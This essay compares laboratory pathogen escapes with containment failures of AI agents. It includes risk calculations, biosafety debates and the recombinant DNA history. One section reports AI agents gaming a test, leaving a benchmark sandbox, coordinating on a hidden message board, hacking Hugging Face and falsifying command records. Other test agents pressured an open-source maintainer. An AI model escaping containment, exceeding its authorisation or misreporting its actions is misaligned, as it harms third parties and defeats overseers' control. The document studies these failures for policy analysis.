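The Lanzhou outbreak infected about 34 times as many people as all 309 laboratory infections on Blacksell and colleagues' list, which excludes the outbreak because it counts as an escape. Such a data set can therefore give a fair picture of the usual accident but show almost nothing about the total harm. The outbreak, the largest known escape of the period, came from a factory, where quantities of bacteria are much larger than in most research laboratories.

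In all four cases the first clear sign was a sick person or animal, or a positive test, outside the laboratory. When nobody falls ill, a failure can stay hidden for much longer. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold store on the NIH campus near Washington, in boxes dating from 1946 to 1964. The same year, a laboratory detected that a harmless influenza strain it had received from the CDC was contaminated with the dangerous H5N1 virus.

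### Two disputed origins

Two much larger events may also belong on the list. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared and infected millions of people. It closely resembled strains from around 1950, although a virus circulating since then should have changed a great deal. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human activity reintroduced the virus, but nobody has established how. It could have come from a laboratory accident, a live vaccine trial or, less probably, a deliberate release. A vaccine trial would be a different kind of failure, because researchers would have given people the virus on purpose in a form they believed was safe.

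The origin of COVID-19 is less certain. The first known cases appeared in Wuhan, a city with a large coronavirus laboratory. In December 2023, Chatham House described the source as undetermined. An expert group advising the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but it could not investigate or exclude a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information the group had requested. Counting COVID-19 as a laboratory escape, or confidently leaving it out, goes beyond this evidence. The choice greatly changes any estimate of the harm that escapes have caused.

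### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no intended access to the internet or to the other agents. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its released models have because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

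According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release drove most of the activity. Its agents turned an internal software service into an unauthorised message board, reached the internet and looked there for help with their tasks. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. Later they gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company says its customers' data was not affected.

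The most detailed outside account comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 of them joined the attack.

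The agents had found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. But they had read the published description of the test and wrongly believed that the scoring system would reject answers that looked like cheating. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check answers for signs of cheating, so days of hacking did not raise their scores.

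Difficult tasks contributed to the problem. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Some agents noticed that they were going too far. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then weighed this against its goal of finding a solution.

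OpenAI had several chances to stop all this earlier. The main dates come from its blog post and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it:

- 12 May: An agent leaves the first note for other agents, during a training run.
- Late May: Agents reach the internet. An internal team sees some of this activity, but the leaders who later handle the security response do not grasp its significance.
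- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and those on call advise that the run need not stop.
- 5 July: After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the software service. They take it offline and repair it, and tests resume on 7 July.
- 8 July: Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
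- 16 July: Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion.
- 19–20 July: A further alarm leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the intrusion.

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alarm that revealed the full problem. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on another company nine days after the intrusion began and four days after the victim announced it. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

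Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In the clearest example, the 27 June alarm, the tool worked and staff identified the right evaluation, but they underestimated how serious the behaviour was. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. According to CyberScoop, it describes the incident as a failure of both alignment and security, meaning that the models had acquired bad habits and had also found weak barriers.

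OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some of its training. It also announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It argues that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, which is plausible, but no outsider has confirmed it. The METR and Redwood investigators had agreed with OpenAI to study only how the agents behaved in one week of July, so they did not assess its safeguards or fixes.

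### The UK AI Security Institute and other tests

A similar incident began at the UK AI Security Institute four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The institute was testing the hacking skills of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Between 25 and 28 July, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet (Willison, 2026, *Incident Report*, which quotes the institute's technical paper).

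The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer into accepting it. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm. The institute noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after it began.

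This barrier was weaker than OpenAI's because the institute had left internet access on, so the agents could reach their targets without breaking out of anything. The limits of their assignment should have restrained them, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated.

Anthropic's four other incidents all occurred in tests built by one outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude had false information, so these cases are better evidence of careless testing than of a model ignoring its limits. Anthropic then scanned a large collection of past transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

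Such searches are valuable because nobody knows how many smaller escapes have gone unnoticed. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Until they do, nobody can compile AI figures comparable to those for select agents, and we will learn little from the well-known cases about how often AI agents escape.

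### Stolen and leaked models

AI models can also escape when their weights are stolen or leaked, though few such cases are publicly known. In October 2022 intruders stole the weights of an image generator from NovelAI, a small American company, and copies spread online. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. A year later a model by the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

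None of these was a break-in at a leading laboratory, and in the last two cases the likely source was someone with legitimate access. The cases provide little evidence about whether a state could steal the weights of a frontier model. The thefts that matter most are probably missing from the record, because a successful spy would have good reason to hide the theft, whereas people who leak a model usually want others to use it.

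People can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. Security around the weights would not have stopped this, because the accounts used the service normally apart from hiding who was behind them.

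### How the causes compare

Ordinary human failings contributed to both the laboratory and the AI cases. Using expired disinfectant in Lanzhou was much the same kind of mistake as choosing a wrong network setting in Anthropic's tests. At Pirbright and OpenAI, people knew about part of the problem and did not act on it in time. Better barriers would have helped in each case, and so would someone with the authority and willingness to stop the work when a warning came.

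Once engineers replace a cracked drain pipe, a virus can no longer escape through it, and the virus does not search for another way out. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were pursuing a goal and kept looking for ways around whatever blocked them from the answer. The company repaired its compromised service in early July, but agents had found another way out by the day after tests resumed. Because they could leave messages for one another, a route that one agent discovered soon became available to hundreds.

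In more than 7% of the transcripts that the METR and Redwood investigators examined, agents also falsified the record of what a command had done. The falsifications were easy to spot, and Greenblatt reports that agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were mostly experimenting with ways to fool the automatic scoring. Still, a laboratory's freezer log may be wrong because staff were careless or dishonest, whereas in AI tests the agents being contained can falsify the records themselves.

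Escaped pathogens have been harder to stop than escaped AI agents. Once *Brucella* had drifted over Lanzhou, the authorities could only test and treat people, and a virus that spreads easily from person to person would have been far worse. OpenAI could halt its agents by shutting down their test runs because the model was still running on OpenAI's computers. It could not have stopped them this way if the weights had also escaped.

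## What small failure rates add up to

A government that relies on containment needs the barriers in all its laboratories to hold year after year. Past escapes give a rough annual failure rate for one laboratory, and a short formula converts that rate into the chance of at least one escape over a longer period.

### At least one escape

Suppose a laboratory has a chance p of an escape in any one year. Its chance of getting through the year safely is 1 − p. If n laboratories work for t years, they have n × t lab-years to get through, and the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n × t times. The chance of at least one escape is therefore:

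1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, applied this formula to laboratories that alter bird flu viruses so they can spread through the air between mammals. They estimated p from the American select agent reports for 2004 to 2010, which include four infections at BSL-3 laboratories that went undetected or unreported. They counted each as an escape, because a worker who doesn't know about an infection takes it home. Registered laboratories accumulated 2,044 lab-years in that time, so p came to about 0.2%. The true rate for BSL-3 is probably higher, since that total also includes BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories.

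If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an escape per year, ten laboratories have about an 18% chance of at least one escape in ten years and about an 86% chance in a hundred. To keep the chance under 1% for a century, the annual rate per laboratory would have to be near 0.001%, which is 200 times lower.

Because the estimate rests on only four infections, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%, using the usual statistical margin of error. That puts the ten-year chance for ten laboratories between 5% and 39%.

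The formula also holds only if escapes are independent, meaning that a failure at one laboratory doesn't change the probability of a failure at another. In practice, laboratories share suppliers, manuals and bad habits. When failures cluster, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives, but several can happen in the same year. Doubt about p has a similar effect. If p is equally likely to be 0.4% or zero, the average is still 0.2%, but the chance of an escape from ten laboratories in a century is 49% instead of 86%.

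The other condition is that p stays the same, which matters more over long periods. If p stays constant, an escape eventually becomes practically certain, but if it started at 0.2% and fell by 5% every year, ten laboratories would have about a 33% chance of ever having an escape.

### Whether an escape spreads

Most escapes end with the first infected person, so the chance of a pandemic is p times the chance that an escaped pathogen spreads widely. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) puts the chance of wide spread at 5% to 60% for a new influenza virus that passes easily between people. With p at 0.2%, the paper estimates that each lab-year of such work carries a 0.01% to 0.1% risk of starting a pandemic. At those rates, ten laboratories working for a century would have a 10% to 63% chance of starting at least one.

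They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lower figure looks like a slip, because their own inputs (24% of seven billion people infected, 1% of them dying) give about 17 million, which also fits their expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per lab-year. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how deadly an altered virus would be in people.

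Klotz and Sylvester also worked out a worst case. An early government assessment of a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas had implied an escape rate of 2.4% a year. At that rate, ten laboratories have a 91% chance of at least one escape in ten years. If 30% of escapes lead to a pandemic, they calculate a 27% chance of a pandemic in that time. That figure is too low on their own assumptions, because they allowed for only one escape. Ten laboratories would average 2.4 escapes in ten years, and the chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic is about 51%.

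The 2.4% figure is doubtful. The government later cut its estimate for the Kansas laboratory from about 70% over 50 years to 0.11%, a more than 600-fold reduction, and a National Research Council committee objected that the new figure rested on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates".

Lipsitch and Inglesby drew partly on a simulation, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, for the chance of spread. It starts with one infected worker at a laboratory in Rotterdam and follows the virus through a model of Dutch households, schools and workplaces. The authorities respond by closing the laboratory, tracing contacts, quarantining households and shutting 90% of the schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks.

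The outcome depends mostly on R0, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. With no response, the chance of an outbreak rises from about 25% at an R0 of 1.1 to over 80% at an R0 above 2. The response keeps that chance under 10% when R0 is 1.5 or lower. Containment becomes much less likely at an R0 of 1.8 or more, as in the 1918 influenza. In 5% to 15% of simulated escapes at the higher R0 values, nobody noticed that the virus had come from a laboratory, so the response never began.

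If R0 was below 1.5, an outbreak was three to five times less likely to start from a laboratory in rural Wales than from one in London. A government can therefore reduce the risk by choosing where it allows the work, even without making any laboratory safer.

### Once in 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam team that altered H5N1, thought these estimates barely applied to his laboratory. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he started from the same American records and adjusted them for his own safeguards. He concluded that an infection would occur among his ten staff less than once in a million years, and one that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

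Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to almost every step:

| Fouchier's step | Effect on the risk | Objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus | Starts below 1 infection in 70,000 worker-years | Zero cases in 2,044 lab-years still allow a rate of up to 3 in 2,044 |
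| Sealed cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 times lower | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 times lower | Some strains have no vaccine, and the recorded rate already reflects vaccination for many pathogens |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times lower | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| Vaccinated, treated staff give off less virus | 100 times lower | Clinical data suggest 5 to 8 times |
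| Quarantine | 100 times lower | No data support the number |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 times lower | The experiments were meant to show what could happen in people |

Fouchier's estimated risk of a pandemic is about 40 million times lower than theirs. His infection rate is 2,000 times lower, and his chance that an infection spreads is 20,000 times lower. Most of the difference in spread comes from the two factors of 100, which both depend heavily on someone noticing the infection in time. If even one infection in twenty went unnoticed, quarantine could cut the overall chance of spread by at most a factor of 20.

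Fouchier was right that an average over all American laboratories may not describe his laboratory well. But his safeguards protect only the people inside it, not people at another laboratory who open a package sent from his. In three accidents at the CDC that became public in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated.

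Fouchier's estimate of once in 33 billion years also leaves out the chance that his reasoning is wrong. If there is one chance in a thousand that the safeguards don't work as he assumed, and the true risk in that case is at the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the combined risk is about one pandemic in ten million years. That is still small for one laboratory, but it is over 3,000 times higher than Fouchier's estimate.

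Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, pointed out that a waiting time of a million years for an infection means a 63% chance of one within that time, not a million years of safety. He also showed how much the expected deaths depend on the other inputs. Even accepting Fouchier's infection rate, he calculated 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year, assuming 30 laboratories, a 10% chance of spread and 140 million deaths.

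In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), Fouchier called the death toll apocalyptic and said that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories had done such work. He conceded that his factor of ten for better equipment and training was an assumption that needed more analysis, and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory. Both men had a position to defend, since Fouchier's research depended on the outcome and Klotz, who works for an arms control organisation, wanted the experiments banned.

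### The official assessment

During the pause on gain-of-function funding, NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks independently. The firm was supposed to estimate the absolute risk but could not. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain that human error dominated the risk, but they found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories and had to take most of their error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. In their model, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail.

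Gryphon could say more about relative risk. According to its slides in *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), published by NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board, a worker handling SARS at BSL-3 is about 3% as likely to become infected as one handling seasonal influenza at BSL-2. An influenza strain that spread like a pandemic virus and killed at least 5% of patients would be riskier than any known natural strain. Gryphon rated every other combination of traits less risky than the natural 1918 virus. If this is right, a small set of experiments accounts for most of the added danger, and strict rules for those few would achieve more than slightly stricter rules for everyone.

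The draft report did include one illustration in absolute terms, which Klotz (2015) quotes in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*. Gryphon estimated that if three unnoticed infections had occurred in 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, those laboratories might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. The number three was a guess, because Gryphon knew of no such infections. Klotz suspected that some had happened, because a worker with influenza would probably assume they had caught it outside the laboratory.

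Gryphon assumed an infection rate of 0.15% per lab-year, close to the 0.2% that the critics used. The gap comes from the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic, which Gryphon put at 0.4% and Lipsitch and Inglesby put at 5% to 60%. Gryphon reached its figure by assuming that 2% of infections cause a local outbreak and that 20% of those outbreaks escape control. Klotz rejected the 2%, arguing that one infected researcher can start a pandemic directly, which would make the risk 50 times higher. The choice of virus may explain part of the difference, since Gryphon's 0.4% was for seasonal influenza, to which many people have some immunity.

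*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses Gryphon's work to estimate a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic from American laboratories. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies by four to cover the rest of the world, for a total of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Over a century, the chance is between just under 2% and about 55%, a range so wide that people who find the low end acceptable and people alarmed by the high end can both cite the assessment.

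The estimate for deliberate release is the least reliable part of all these calculations. Gryphon calculated that if a theft secretly infected a member of the public just once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents, but laboratory records are of little use in predicting whether such thefts will happen that often.

Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated how routine testing of laboratory workers affects the chance of an outbreak. The simulation began with one worker infected with a virus like the original SARS-CoV-2, in a laboratory of 20 workers with a surrounding community of 980 people. Without routine testing, the chance of an outbreak of 50 or more infections was 42%. Weekly tests cut it to 20–30%, and tests five times a week to 12–19%, depending on how accurate the tests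 were and how quickly infected workers isolated.

High-containment laboratories do not routinely test workers who feel well, so this would be a real improvement. Its effect over a century is more modest. With p at 0.2%, the chance that ten laboratories cause at least one such outbreak in that time falls from about 57% to 21% in the best of these cases.

### The same sum for a ban

A ban also has a failure rate. Someone may evade it, and people who work in secret are unlikely to follow safety rules that would give them away. The expected cost of a ban is:

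chance of evasion × expected harm from hidden work + benefits lost

The expected harm under a ban should be compared with the expected harm from open work under safeguards. Ten open laboratories, each with a 0.2% chance of an escape per year, have about a 2% chance together. If, for illustration, a ban closed nine of them and the tenth continued in secret with a 2% annual escape rate, the overall risk would stay about the same. If the hidden laboratory were only three times as dangerous as an open one, the ban would cut the risk by about 70%. In general, a ban that leaves one laboratory in ten running reduces escapes as long as hidden work is less than ten times as dangerous as open work.

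Hidden work is more dangerous both before and after an escape. The Rotterdam simulation and the testing model show that controlling an outbreak depends heavily on finding the first cases quickly, and a secret laboratory has a strong reason not to report them.

The benefits lost are at least as hard to estimate. The US Government Accountability Office's *High Risk Research* (2026) finds that altering potential pandemic pathogens has advanced scientific knowledge, but that there is no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the benefits should be compared with what the same money and time would achieve in other research. On that view, a ban sacrifices little where researchers can answer the same questions with safer methods. For AI, the equivalent question is how much of the hoped-for benefit narrower systems could provide.

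The risk of evasion adds up over time, as the risk of escape does. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there were a 2% chance that someone would succeed in secretly breaking a ban on superintelligence. The chance of at least one breach would be 18% after ten years and 64% after fifty. The yearly chance would probably rise, because the cost of building a given AI system keeps falling.

Containment of AI does no better with similar made-up numbers. If five companies each had a 1% yearly chance of losing the weights of a dangerous model, the chance of at least one loss over ten years would be 39%. Nobody has measured the real rate, and the UK AI Security Institute's ten bad runs out of 122 can't be used to estimate it because those agents had open internet access. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is a poor assumption for AI because companies use similar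 methods and copies of one model share the same faults.

### Risk that accumulates and risk incurred once

In all these calculations, risk builds up over time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a state risk, which grows the longer one stays in a certain state. He contrasts it with a step risk, which comes from a particular transition and ends when the transition is complete. Storing a dangerous virus is a state risk. Building the first superintelligence would be mainly a step risk, if people could trust the resulting system from then on.

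Against a state risk, containment can be permanent only if the yearly risks add up to a small total even over a very long time. This can happen if the dangerous work ends, an escape does limited harm, or p keeps falling. Ritterson and Casagrande report that the airline accident rate fell over four decades to about a third of its early 1970s level, after the United States began collecting reports of mistakes without punishing those who made them. But ten laboratories, each with a yearly risk of 0.2%, would need a rate 200 times lower from the start to keep their combined risk under 1% for a century.

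Otherwise containment works only for a limited time, which the formula can roughly estimate. If people would accept a 10% chance of an escape, those ten laboratories could run for about five years.

Whether delaying superintelligence is worth the risk depends on what people do with the time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that building it today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, that safety research reduces this risk by a tenth each year, and that each year of waiting adds a 1% risk from a stolen model or a secret project. Waiting eight years gives the lowest total risk, about 16%. Waiting thirty years gives about 27%, which is worse than not waiting at all. Without progress in the research, every year of waiting would add to the danger. If waiting carried no risk, it would make sense to continue for as long as the research kept making progress.

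## Recombinant DNA: from moratorium to relaxed rules

The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975. Biologists spent most of that time preparing for the meeting at Asilomar, where they replaced the moratorium with containment rules. NIH began to loosen those rules in December 1978 and had dismantled most of them by 1982. Participants and historians disagree about whether NIH was following the evidence or yielding to competitive pressure.

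### A voluntary stop

Paul Berg's decision to shelve his cancer-virus experiment in 1971 applied only to his own laboratory. Two years later, far more people could do such work. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cut DNA so that pieces from different organisms could stick together. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981 and ran the policy that followed, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that someone responded, "Now we can combine any DNA."

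On the last morning of the conference, the scientists who had not yet left voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group for a single day in April 1974. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1 experiments used plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can copy and pass on, to give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have.
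- Type 2 experiments joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

In both cases the group feared that *E. coli*, which can swap genes with other bacteria, would spread the new DNA widely. The group advised researchers to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the group kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

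Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama gave up Type 1 experiments he had already begun, and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, who studied gut infections in London, was unhappy with the letter. *Nature* had dropped a word from its version, which made it look like a ban on his long-standing research, and he wished the academy had presented its statement "less pompously". The National Library of Medicine's history notes protests from many other scientists, but according to both that history and Grace's, everyone observed the moratorium.

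No breach came to light, though nobody inspected the laboratories. That is still an impressive result for a request with no penalties. The field was small, the signatories were among its leading figures, and scientists knew that a conference early the next year would reconsider the matter.

### Asilomar

Berg chose the participants for the February 1975 conference, about 90 from the United States and about 60 from other countries. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they publish nothing until the conference ended. Most of the scientists worked in the field they were about to regulate, and Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, regretted the lack of ecologists.

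The organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from the meeting's agenda. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, later credited the meeting's success to this focus on scientific questions, according to Grace. The historian Sheldon Krimsky criticised the organisers for ignoring commercial uses and possible misuse. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants received its open letter on the third day but never formally discussed it.

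James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, an organiser, asked him what had changed in six months. Nobody had much new evidence about the risks. Anderson asked the working group's members which of them had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience.

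Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, offered a way out of the deadlock by urging his colleagues to design bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, an approach known as biological containment. In a session with lawyers, one of them, Roger Dworkin, described how the courts might treat a laboratory whose work had made someone ill, which made the scientists more determined to agree on rules of their own. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people, including Watson, voted against it the next day.

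*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) divided experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Minimal precautions were enough for combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature. DNA from mammals and birds was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so it required a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host. Existing precautions were not good enough for a few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

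The organisers expected the rules to change. They wanted protection to be "greater at the beginning", with regular reassessments that could tighten or loosen the precautions for an experiment. They also called for research on whether laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, which biologists knew little about. Relaxing the rules later would therefore be consistent with the agreement, provided that the research came first.

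### Two kinds of barrier

An NIH committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, met the day after the conference ended and adopted its statement as interim rules. The full guidelines followed in the summer of 1976. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), explains that they set two requirements for each kind of experiment, one for the laboratory and one for the organism. The four physical levels were forerunners of today's biosafety levels:

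| Level | Laboratory |
|---|---|
| P1 | Like the microbiology laboratory of an ordinary hospital |
| P2 | Adds safety cabinets for certain procedures |
| P3 | Adds an inward flow of air through the whole room |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that staff reach into through built-in gloves, with further barriers around them |

The biological levels, EK1 to EK3, take their name from *E. coli* K-12, a strain taken from a hospital patient in the 1920s and kept in laboratories since. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with approved plasmids or bacterial viruses. For EK2, laboratory tests had to show that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria would preserve the new DNA outside laboratory conditions. EK3 also required tests in animals or people to confirm that result.

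Curtiss bred the best-known EK2 strain and named it χ1776, after the year of American independence. It needed nutrients that laboratories supply but that are scarce in nature, and it was sensitive to sunlight and to the bile it would meet in the gut. Other researchers failed every time they tried to establish it in rats and mice that had no gut bacteria to compete with it. In later tests in people, however, disabled strains survived better than expected. Grace concludes that the safer hosts were less safe than they had seemed.

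Even an imperfect second barrier can be valuable. Suppose one bacterium in a million escapes the laboratory and one in 100 million of those survives. If the two barriers fail independently, only one bacterium in 100 trillion escapes and survives. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so on these figures one would escape and survive for every hundred litres grown, which is why large volumes needed stricter rules.

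One barrier could partly replace the other. For example, the guidelines required either P4 with an EK2 host or P3 with an EK3 host for random pieces of monkey DNA. In practice, researchers could not always meet either requirement. A press cutting in Fornell (1977), *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, describes industrial researchers who approved of the guidelines' safety aspects but could not work on *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that make most antibiotics. The containment rules effectively banned those experiments because they required P4 laboratories, which the cutting says did not exist, and host bacteria that nobody had yet certified as safe.

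Some critics doubted that laboratories could follow even the basic rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) quotes a Harvard scientist who pointed out that every containment level called for insect control, but the scientist's own fifty-year-old building was infested with ants that nobody seemed able to get rid of.

### The Cambridge moratorium

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started.

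The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed the next month. This is useful evidence because the board members, who had no careers at stake, heard both sides and reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists. The city also made the guidelines compulsory for everyone doing the research there, whereas NIH could enforce them only at institutions it funded. Several other towns did the same, as did New York State and Maryland.

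Congress considered going further. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber. By that October, Berg believed the evidence no longer supported his original fears, and he opposed one of the bills as a threat to useful research.

### How the rules came down

The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, considers this a bigger problem than the guidelines' strictness. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he argues that proposals to change the rules may have looked like attempts to break them.

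The first revision took from spring 1977 to December 1978. NIH sent a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing. It then lowered the containment level for experiments in general and exempted those it judged least hazardous. The new rules "greatly eased" the requirements for *E. coli* K-12, the most widely used host, according to a National Library of Medicine note to an excerpt from Fredrickson's diary about exempting the bacterium.

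The revised guidelines also created a standing procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose a change, the public had at least 30 days to comment, and the committee voted after an open meeting. NIH used this procedure to amend the guidelines 13 times by August 1982, roughly once every three months. Over those years, NIH exempted many more experiments, lowered the containment levels for most of the rest, and required fewer advance approvals. Walters writes that by about 1982 only a few vestiges of oversight remained, and local institutions handled those.

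The committee that oversaw the rules became broader as the rules weakened. It began with 14 members, all scientists. From late 1978 it had 25, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, ethics or public health. Each institution's safety committee also had to include two people from outside the institution.

The committee was nearly abolished in 1980 and 1981, when some of the people who had organised Asilomar wanted to end it and make the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's chair, former congressman Ray Thornton, kept both the committee and the compulsory rules but agreed to relax the rules further.

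### The evidence for relaxing them

In June 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of K-12. They concluded that the strain was harmless and that researchers could not turn it into a pathogen by inserting recombinant DNA. K-12 does not normally settle in the human gut, and a bacterium needs more than one extra piece of DNA to cause an epidemic. Anderson and a colleague had already presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria, but according to Fredrickson the debate there moved too fast for participants to think such points through. The Falmouth conclusion applied only to K-12.

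Biologists had meanwhile learned that many animal genes contain stretches of DNA, called introns, that an animal cell cuts out of its working copy of the gene before making a protein. Bacteria generally cannot do this, so a random piece of animal DNA was much less likely to make a bacterium produce something harmful than people had feared in 1975.

Supporters of relaxing the rules also pointed to experience. By about 1978, researchers had completed more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA without any sign of harm. This was weak statistical evidence, because by the usual rule for zero cases it excludes only a rate of harm above about one in 80 investigations. The researchers had also worked under containment, so their record could not show what would happen without it. The argument was much stronger by 1983, when Talbot counted millions of recombinant organisms in thousands of laboratories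 and still no demonstrated hazard, but NIH had already relaxed the rules.

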